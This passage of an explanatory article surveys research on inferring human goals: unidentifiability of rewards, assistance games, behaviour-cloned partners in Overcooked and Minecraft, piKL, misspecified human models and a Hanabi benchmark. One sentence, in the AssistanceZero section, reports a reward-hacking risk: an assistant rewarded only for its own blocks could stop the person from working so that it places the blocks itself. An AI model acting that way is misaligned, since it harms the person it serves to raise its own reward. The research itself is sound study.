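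Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true pair also gives a pair that fits the observed policy. Its description is only two minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity can hardly distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a full description of how people plan would have to include. People also disagree about which choices are rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, so we can't tell which description is right from the human policy alone. If each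 extra bit of program length halves the prior probability, a true pair that needs 20 more bits than a degenerate one starts out about a million times less likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with examples but do not prove it. Their argument does not depend on it, because if the true pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity still could not single it out, and the mirror image would remain. The proofs do depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is.

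### What an assistant can assume instead

Armstrong and Mindermann, like almost everyone, reject the idea that people systematically do the opposite of what they want. But they argue that this judgement can't come from observed behaviour alone. They call it a normative assumption and think that people share many such assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what somebody else wants.

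The goal the designer infers depends on what the designer assumes about how the person plans. Suppose the two goals at the fork are equally likely. The designer is 99% sure that the person takes the path she prefers on nine mornings out of ten, and allows a 1% chance that she takes the other path that often. If she turns left on nine mornings out of ten for years, the designer's estimate of the probability that she wants the bakery approaches 99% and stays there. With the same data, the estimate would have stayed at 50% if the designer had considered the two ways of planning equally likely.

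The common assumption of noisy rationality excludes the perverse planner, but it can be wrong because it treats mistakes as random, and many human errors are systematic. If someone walks to the bakery every evening because she always forgets that it closes early, a system that makes this assumption will infer that she wants to stand outside a closed shop. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and analyses how much error the inference can tolerate.

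Another reply is to collect data from several tasks. This removes the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe, but it can't rule out the mirror image, which predicts the same behaviour as the original in every task.

Tasks with known goals are more useful. If someone asks the person to walk to the park and she turns right, she probably plans well, so a left turn on a free morning is evidence that she wants the bakery. With enough such tasks, the assistant could learn her biases and correct for them in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) pursue this kind of approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The approach still requires assuming that the person adopts the goal she is given and plans for it as she does for her own goals.

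Once the assistant knows a person's bias, the bias can even help it learn what she wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a dangerous hole, with rewards on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so the assistant can't infer her preference from her action. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so the assistant can infer her goal.

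The assistant could also look beyond behaviour to the reasoning that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls. Either she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she will win, or she wants to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win and judges from his confident play that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could read the procedure in her head could tell which estimate she used, but would first have to know what the parts of that procedure stand for, which is difficult with a brain.

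Two papers replace the assumption of optimal behaviour with weaker ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines data from several demonstrators, each of whom may fall short of the optimum by a limited amount. The method keeps only the rewards that no demonstrator's behaviour rules out. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still learning the task and improves over time. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

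### When the ambiguity matters

An assistant may not need to know the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise by comparing what a source of data leaves open with what the intended use requires. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision, the ambiguity is harmless. They work out what remains open for several sources when the amount of data is unlimited and the assumed model of the human is correct:

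| Source of data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and how rewards are divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two clips | Only the rewards of transitions that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of any two clips | At least the scale of the rewards |

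Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 4.5 for entering a square and a penalty of 5 for leaving it one step later cancel out, because discounting reduces the penalty to 4.5. This happens on every route through the square, so the person's choices don't change, and observing the policy can't show whether the reward includes the shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit for noisily rational experts, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces.

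A person who compares two clips without error always picks the better one, whether it is slightly better or much better, so their choices don't reveal the size of the gap. Noisy comparisons can reveal it because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, people make fewer errors when the gap is larger. This works only if real mistakes follow that formula exactly and the person judges each pair many times.

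Comparisons can therefore reveal more about a person's goal than her complete policy does.

Skalse and colleagues find that most of these ambiguities are harmless if the assistant only needs an optimal policy for the environment where it learned. The same ambiguities can be serious in a different environment. Suppose pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability. The button is worth 5 on average whether the reward is 10 for reaching A and 0 for B, or 0 for A and 10 for B, so no observed policy can distinguish the two rewards. If someone rewires the button so that it always leads to A, pressing it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the dynamics change. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state a person arrives in as well as on her action.

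An assistant often creates this kind of change by helping. A person alone at the fork can reach only the bakery or the park. An assistant with a car can also take her to the café, but it can learn nothing from her policy at the fork about how much she wants to go there.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to act in such cases. According to them, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Their method instead chooses the option whose loss is smallest under the worst reward in the set:

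choice = the x that minimises the maximum loss L(r, x) over all feasible r

Suppose each place is worth between 0 and 1, and the assistant knows only that the bakery is at least as good as the park. If it drives to the bakery, it could lose 1, because the café might be worth 1 and the bakery 0. Driving to the café carries the same risk, and choosing between the two by coin toss reduces the worst-case average loss to 0.5. If the person then says that she prefers the bakery to the café, the assistant can drive to the bakery without risking any loss, even though it still doesn't know what any of the places is worth. If the worst-case loss stays too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback where possible.

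The person's beliefs can be as hard to identify as her goal. She may have turned left because she wants to go to the park and believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is on the left. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to an agent's model of the world, and examines which actions remain possible in a new situation when the observer is unsure of that model. This matters for an assistant because someone with a false belief may need directions more than a lift.

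### An assistant that changes the situation

So far the assistant has only watched. In the work of Kleine Büning and colleagues, it can influence which situations the person faces. They study an assistance game that runs over many episodes:

1. The assistant commits to a policy for the whole episode.
2. The human sees this policy and responds with her own.
3. Both play until the episode ends.
4. The assistant sees either her whole response, meaning what she would do in every state, or only the trajectory of the episode.

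An assistant might control which doors open in a maze while a person walks towards a target. Once the assistant commits to a policy, the person faces an ordinary maze with a fixed layout. A different policy would have given her a different maze, so in choosing its policy the assistant also chooses the environment in which she shows what she wants.

Ng and Russell's test still applies, but the transition tables now also depend on the assistant's policy. Each episode adds inequalities, and the feasible reward set contains only the rewards that satisfy all of them.

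### One response that fixes the reward

Theorem 2 in the paper assumes that the human responds optimally and that the assistant can create any transition dynamics. Under these assumptions, the assistant has a policy for which a single response from the human fits only the true reward and its rescaled or shifted versions, including the constant reward.

The proof constructs an environment in which she is indifferent between two actions in every state but one. A version with three places, A, B and C, shows how it works. Suppose they are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her. In each place she has two options. The first always takes her to one of the three places at random, with equal probability. The second depends on where she is:

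| Where she is | Where the second option leads | What choosing the first option implies |
|---|---|---|
| A | B for certain | B is at most halfway between A and C |
| B | A or C, with equal probability | B is at least halfway between A and C |
| C | A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 | C is at least as good as A |

If she picks the first option everywhere, the reward for B must be exactly halfway between the rewards for A and C, and the reward for C can't be lower than the reward for A. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C satisfy this, as do 10, 15 and 20, but 0, 1.5 and 2 do not. No other behaviour could determine the reward more precisely than this one response does.

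To design this environment, however, the assistant had to know that B was halfway between the other two. The theorem proves that a perfect environment exists, but the assistant can't build it without knowing the reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the assistant can check a guess. It builds the environment that would be perfect if the guess were right and sees whether her response is consistent only with that reward and its variants. If B is worth 1.5, she will take the certain trip from A to B, and the guess fails.

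The construction assumes that the assistant can send a person anywhere with any probability it chooses. Few assistants can do this, and one that opens doors can't. Kleine Büning and colleagues call this assumption very strong, and add that good cooperation usually doesn't require knowing the exact reward, since other rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. The human must also respond optimally, and the construction depends on how she breaks ties. At A and B, her two options are equally good. A real person could easily take the certain trip at A and the random one at B, and that response would also fit a reward of 1.5 for B.

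### Learning by linear programming

For an assistant with more limited influence, Kleine Büning and colleagues propose an algorithm that improves its guess from episode to episode:

1. Commit to a policy and observe the human's whole response.
2. Turn the response into inequalities and add them to those from earlier episodes.
3. Find a reward function that satisfies all of them.
4. Work out the best joint behaviour for both players under that reward, and commit to the assistant's half of it in the next episode.

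The third step is to solve a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The algorithm draws the weights at random each time so that it tries different parts of the feasible set. It requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which removes irrelevant differences in scale. If the program returns the constant reward, the algorithm draws new weights and tries again.

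The algorithm's average regret provably falls to zero under one main condition. Whenever a wrong reward leads to a bad plan, the human must have an optimal response to that plan that the wrong reward would not predict. If she breaks ties between optimal responses at random, she will eventually choose such a response, which rules out the wrong reward. If no response ever contradicts the wrong reward, the assistant can keep making the same mistake.

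Planning becomes harder when the person makes mistakes. Suppose she can go directly to a reward of 2 or enter a side room, where the assistant decides whether she finds a reward of 1 or nothing. If she is noisily rational with β = 1 and the side room holds the 1, she takes the 2 with probability 0.73 and earns 1.73 on average. If the side room is empty, she takes the 2 with probability 0.88 and earns 1.76 on average. The assistant should therefore leave the room empty, even though that removes a reward. But if she is already in the side room, it should offer the 1. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that when humans are noisily rational, the assistant may have no policy that is best from every starting state, and they use an approximate planning method instead.

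### Tests in mazes and random problems

The experiments tested the approach in two simulated settings. In Maze-Maker, a human and an assistant move a cart around a 7 by 7 grid to collect rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which disappear once collected. At each step, the assistant unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the human tries to move it in one of four directions. The move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the cart to a random neighbouring cell. With 49 positions and eight combinations of remaining rewards, there are 392 states. The other setting consisted of randomly generated problems with 200 states and four actions for each player.

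In the first test, the simulated human responded optimally and the assistant saw her whole response. The comparison method used only her response to the first, randomly chosen policy. Over 5 runs, the linear-programming algorithm's regret per episode fell noticeably, and within a few episodes it was well below the comparison method's in both settings. An optimal human who faces the same maze again will respond in the same way unless there are ties, so repeated observations would have added little and the comparison is fairer than it looks.

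In the second test, the human was noisily rational with β = 10, and the assistant saw only trajectories of about ten steps. The assistant did not know β, so it used a Bayesian method to estimate β and the rewards together. This time the comparison method also received a new trajectory in every episode, but always from the same environment. Its estimates improved too, but over 10 runs the assistant that changed its policy learned much more from its trajectories, which is more direct evidence that variety helps than the first test gave.

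The paper shows the results as curves and doesn't state the size of the gap. The simulated humans planned exactly as the assistant assumed, so the tests don't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Each human also knew the assistant's policy before she acted, which a real person rarely would. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave to future work the case in which the human sees only the assistant's actions.

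### Variety as well as amount

Other research supports the same conclusion. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observing two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can identify that reward up to a constant. Observing a single expert whose environment changes over time would also work. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another 2022 proof that learning from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the learned reward works in others, even if the data don't fully identify it. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this idea into a method that chooses each new environment for what it is likely to reveal.

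A shared task doesn't automatically provide this variety. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original assistance game takes place in a single environment, so the ambiguity remains even though the human can actively teach. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player leads and a boundedly rational follower responds. It shows that observing one fixed pair of policies can be too little to learn even a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

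The access budget Q/N measures only the amount of data. Suppose a person can walk to the bakery, the park or the café, but only two of the three paths are open each morning. If the same two are open for 100 mornings, an assistant that watches her every morning never learns how the third place compares. If a different pair is open on each of three mornings, the assistant can learn her complete order of preference, provided she always takes the path she prefers. If she always took the path she liked less, the assistant would infer the reverse order.

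## Models of the human built from little data

An assistant whose access budget has run out can build a model of the person from the real actions it has recorded, instead of filling in random actions. The model predicts what she would do in situations the recordings don't cover, and the assistant can practise with the model for as long as necessary. Researchers have tried this with fewer than 20 recorded sessions per task.

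### A cloned partner in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) is an early test of the idea. It uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. The five kitchens are difficult in different ways. One is so cramped that the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another neither cook can serve a soup alone.

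Many successful game-playing systems learned through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues explain why this works better for competition than for cooperation. An agent that has trained only with perfect players plans for the other player to be perfect too. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, which in their example expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent picks the option that would earn 8 points if its partner did her part, and it gets 1 point when she doesn't.

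For each kitchen, the researchers kept 12 to 17 recordings of two people playing together, each about 1,200 steps long. They left out very poor games, so the data describe fairly competent players. They split the recordings into two groups and trained a behaviour-cloning model, or clone, on each. The first clone was the assistant's training partner. The second, which they call the proxy human, replaced a real person in the tests. Each clone learned from roughly 18,000 actions. To help it generalise from so few, the researchers represented the kitchen as 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative position of the closest onion.

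The assistant learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, with the clone's choices as part of the environment. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The assistant trained with the clone did better than the self-play agents. In one kitchen, it used both pots, whereas the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one.

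Sixty people recruited online then each played in all five kitchens with one type of assistant. The clone-trained assistant scored higher than both alternatives (self-play and training with a population of other agents) in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results in two kitchens to the clone, which they consider a very poor model of people there.

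The clone may have helped because it acts more randomly than a self-play agent, which exposes the assistant to more varied situations during training, rather than because it resembles people. Carroll and colleagues did not rule this out, but they think it is unlikely to be the main cause, because agents trained with a population failed in similar ways even though that training should also add variety.

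A different experiment shows how much an assistant's performance depends on the way it uses its model of the human. The researchers gave one planning program the exact policy of the proxy human, and it worked well with that partner. They gave another the clone trained on the other half of the recordings, and it got stuck in loops. The proxy and the clone imitated the same kind of players in the same kitchens, but the second planner failed because it relied on each predicted move being right.

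### How small mistakes add up

The clones also got stuck, for example when two of them kept walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position.

A clone's errors can compound. It learns what people do in the states that people reach, so a small mistake may take it to a state that is rare in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse, which leads to stranger states and more mistakes. A person who drops an onion picks it up again, but if nobody dropped one in the recordings, the clone has no example to follow.

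The effect grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose a clone leaves familiar situations with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns to them. On average, it spends about 5 steps off course in a task of 100 steps and about 368 in a task of 1,000. A person who makes mistakes just as often but corrects each one within a step would average 0.1 steps off course in the shorter task and 1 in the longer. A test that only compares predictions with recorded actions would not reveal this difference, because it puts the clone back on the human's path after every prediction.

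As one remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest having people play with the current assistant from time to time and retraining the clone on the new recordings. This adds examples from the situations that the assistant creates, but it requires more access to people.

### Combining the clone with planning

Assuming that people are rational has the opposite weakness. A rational model always knows how to get back on course, because it can work out the best action in any state, but real people are slower and less consistent. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches. Their model looks for actions that earn a high reward and pays a penalty for departing from a clone:

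score of a policy π = expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ clone)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if they are identical. For a single decision, the policy with the highest score is

π(a) ∝ clone(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a. Suppose a builder can place the next block, which is worth 1, or wander off, which is worth 0, and the clone gives these options probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. With λ = 1, the combined model places the block with probability 0.54. With λ = 0.5, the figure is 0.76, and with λ = 10 it is 0.32, close to the clone's.

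The formula connects the three designs. If λ is very large, only the clone matters. If the clone treats all actions as equally likely, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Between these cases, the choice among actions of similar value depends on the recordings, and the reward outweighs the clone where the clone would waste many steps. An action to which the clone gives zero probability keeps zero probability at any λ, whatever its reward.

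Jacob and colleagues called their version for the board game Diplomacy piKL-hedge, and later work uses the name piKL for the whole approach. In chess and Go, they added the clone to Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. There, a search setting plays the part of λ. The following figures show how often each model's most likely move matched the one a person played, using the best of the settings they tried:

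| Players predicted | Clone alone | Clone with search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

The gains in prediction were small, but the combined model also played much better. At some settings it won more than 90% of its games against the clone and still predicted people better. In chess, search helped most with the strongest players, who probably plan further ahead. But the chess clones had each learned from roughly 10 million games, so these results don't show whether the method works with little data.

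### A house that only the human can see

Laidlaw and colleagues tried all three designs on a small set of recordings. In their Minecraft game, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can wait, move, place a block or break one, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are available at any moment. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building a step closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes it a step further away. The blueprints come from a collection of houses people had designed in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

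The assistant can do some jobs without knowing much about the house. For example, it can dig out the rest of the foundation once the person has marked the outline. It needs more specific information to add decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first kept the human model fixed and looked for a way to train an assistant with it. PPO barely worked. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places are wrong and each loses it a point, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by keeping the person from working and placing the blocks itself.

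Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal as a separate task. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and the reward. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which house she wants, so AssistanceZero's network has four outputs, all computed from the history of the game:

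- the actions that look promising for the assistant
- the total reward it can expect from here on
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

To choose an action, the program runs many simulated continuations. In each one it repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring those with high estimated value and those it has rarely tried.
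2. It draws the person's action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and averages the reward over all the houses that are still possible.
4. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and updates the values of the actions that led there.

The averaging in the third step makes the assistant cautious when it knows little. If a stone block belongs in a certain place with probability 0.4, placing it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is better for the assistant to wait. If the person then builds half a stone wall and the probability rises to 0.8, placing the block is worth 0.6.

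The network can learn to predict the house because the researchers choose the blueprint for each training episode and can compare the prediction with it. At first, its predictions leaned too much towards the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. Removing the penalty reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from about 25% to 18% in one comparison, and removing the memory of earlier steps reduced it to roughly zero.

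In tests with a cloned human and new houses, the results were as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did just as well when the researchers switched off the search during the test, so its advantage over PPO comes from what it learned in training rather than from extra computing time at each move.

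### Eight models from 18 episodes

To build models of the human, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses. In half of the episodes the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers had assigned the houses, so they knew the goal in every episode, and a model could learn how behaviour depends on the goal. This approach assumes that people build a house they chose themselves in the same way as one assigned to them.

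The team compared eight models. Two used no recordings and assumed that people pursue the reward; one was trained with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three were clones trained on the solo episodes, the assisted episodes or both. The last three used piKL with each of these clones. The clones had memory of earlier steps, so a single model can cover people of different skill by, for example, identifying a slow builder from her first moves.

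The researchers measured prediction error by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the person really took. Lower is better. They also let each model build houses alone and compared its progress with that of people:

| Model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
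| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, all episodes | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.15. piKL gave it 0.14, and the PPO model gave it about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions. The PPO model does so badly because it assigns high probability to the efficient action, and people often do something else.

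The clone predicts single actions best but builds far too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding error. The two columns of building results matter because an assistant practises with the model over whole episodes. The PPO model almost finishes the house in five minutes, which leaves the assistant little to help with. The clone has laid only a sixth of the house by the time a real person would have laid two fifths.

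piKL gives up a little accuracy on each action and gets close to the human pace. Part of this match is due to tuning. When the researchers made the reward count for more, the piKL model completed 60% of the house in five minutes and its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. When they made the clone count for more, it completed 36% and its cross-entropy fell to 1.91. They chose the setting in between partly because its speed was close to people's. The match therefore shows that one setting can give both a human pace and good predictions, but it isn't an independent test of the model.

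With so little data, the details of training also mattered. The clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.56 without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. It rose to 2.41 without artificially varied copies of the recordings. A clone that used only the solo half of the episodes had a cross-entropy of 2.11.

The team then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two that assumed rationality produced the worst. This supports the view that a better model of the human leads to a better assistant, although all the partners in this comparison were simulated.

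### Results with real people

The final test involved 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with the assistant from AssistanceZero and piKL, with an assistant that had learned by supervised fine-tuning, and with an expert human player. Nobody told the participants what kind of assistant they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

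| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

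The assistant's fine-tuning was meant to resemble the usual training of language models. The assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a cloned builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and then learned to imitate the expert helper from only nine recorded episodes. A company that fine-tunes a language model can collect far more examples. The low rating shows that imitation works badly with nine episodes, but it might work better with more.

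In the study, recordings of five people were enough to train an assistant that 16 people found useful in houses that were not in its training data. The study did not include assistants trained with the other human models, so it doesn't show how much of this result is due to piKL.

### How wrong a model can be

No model of a person is exact. A rough model can be good enough when the assistant only has to choose a response, such as whether to lift a table or work alone. Inferring what the person wants is more sensitive to the model's errors, because the assistant uses the model to interpret every action it observes.

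In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, the system's model of the person mattered more than the person's biases. When the system knew how a simulated person was irrational, some biases made her reward harder to infer and others made it easier. These effects were much smaller than the drop in performance when the system wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality. For example, one simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. The system that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the nearby reward was almost as valuable as the larger one.

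Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model always leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Their assistant picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one:

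D = Σ_a π_real(a) × log(π_real(a) / π_assumed(a))

Their first result is that a small error in the model of the human can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, there is a possible human whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of its largest possible value.

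They illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. If her reward parameter θ is close to 0, low numbers are worth more to her, and if it is close to 1, high numbers are. Suppose θ is close to 0, but she vastly overestimates the value of numbers in a tiny interval next to 1. She hardly ever picks from the interval because it is so narrow, so her policy is almost identical to the assumed one. However, each number in the interval is more likely to be picked than any number outside it. If the only recorded choice is from this interval, the assistant concludes that θ is close to 1.

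Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's bias has to sit exactly on the recorded actions. Their second result adds a condition that excludes them. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires this curve to bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then the average squared error of the inferred reward satisfies

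average of (θ_inferred − θ_real)² ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is now the average divergence over the states that the person visits.

With unlimited recordings, no model can predict the person better on average than her real policy does, and the assumed model with the correct θ falls short of that limit by exactly D. The θ that the assistant picks can therefore beat the correct one by at most D. Because of the curvature, any θ at a distance d from the assistant's choice does worse than that choice by at least c × d² / 2. If d is the distance to the correct θ, then c × d² / 2 can't exceed D, which gives the bound. Halving the guaranteed distance requires cutting the model's error D to a quarter.

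The constant c depends on how strongly the person's goal affects her behaviour. The theorem deals with continuous parameters, but an example with two goals shows why this matters. Suppose a person opens the left cupboard on 55% of mornings if she wants tea and 45% if she wants coffee, and the assistant's model swaps the two figures. The divergence is only 0.02, but if she wants tea and opens the left cupboard on 55 of 100 mornings, the probability the assistant gives to tea falls from 0.5 to 0.12. Now suppose the real figures are 90% and 10%, and the model uses 70% and 30%. The divergence is almost six times as large, at 0.12, but on average each morning still moves the assistant's belief towards her actual goal.

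Log-concavity often seems natural, because making chocolate more rewarding will not turn someone who prefers it towards vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also found an ordinary navigation problem on a 3 by 3 grid that violates the condition. In that problem, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Anyone relying on the bound has to check the condition first, and Hong and colleagues warn that the inference could otherwise fail badly without anyone noticing.

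The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a person with false beliefs about what her actions do, the paper limits D to a multiple of the error in those beliefs. In the paper's grid tasks, with five actions, a reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, that multiple is 75,000, so the bound would allow almost any error in the reward even if her beliefs were only slightly wrong.

The experiments are more encouraging. In the grid tasks, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In each case, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward.

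The researchers also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a clone on all the recordings and treated it as the true human. They then gave the assistant models of the human ranging from near-perfect play to this clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the assistant inferred where the landing pad was. This is limited evidence about real people, because the clone both produced the behaviour and served as the best model of it. The assistant also had to infer only one number, whereas a Minecraft house has over a thousand positions to fill.

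### A benchmark that rations human data

Studies of human models are hard to compare because they use different people and recordings. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test with a deliberately small amount of human data. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give a limited number of hints. The best possible score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. All players know the goal, so the challenge tests only how well an assistant fits in with the way people play.

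The researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online community whose members share conventions for giving hints. They published 3,079 of these games, about 2% of the total, for others to train on. They used the full collection to build four artificial players, called human proxies, which they keep on a server so that nobody can train with them. A team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. In an optional second part, its agent predicts the moves in unseen human games.

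The proxies use the same idea as piKL, with reinforcement learning in place of search. Each began as a clone and then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. Even with the full data, teams of pure clones scored zero in 71% of three-player games, compared with 0.27% for the proxies. However, the two-player proxies matched the exact human move 3 to 8 percentage points less often than their clones.

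The first leaderboard includes these average scores with the proxies:

| Method | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Published games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | Published games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions in its prompt | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
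| Clone | Published games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Off-belief learning, which trains without human data, achieved the best two-player result under the challenge's rules. The best response to a clone, which Carroll and colleagues used in Overcooked, came second, but would have come first with about 50 times as many games. The extra data added about 3 points with two players and 7 with three, so cloning can work when recordings are plentiful, but the published games were too few for it to beat a good method that uses no human data. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and is much older than the strongest current models, so its scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

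The clone had the lowest prediction error and the lowest score of all the two-player methods on the leaderboard. The best response to a clone predicted human moves poorly but scored more than nine times as much. A good partner needs to respond well to a person without necessarily acting like one, so a clone is more useful as a practice partner for the assistant than as the assistant itself.

No real people took part in the evaluation, and Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need to be tested in games with people. An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), paired Hanabi agents with unfamiliar human players. Both a piKL agent and a best response to a clone scored higher overall with these partners than human experts did. However, the samples were small, and with expert partners, human experts clearly outscored the AI agents.

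### Language models as simulated users

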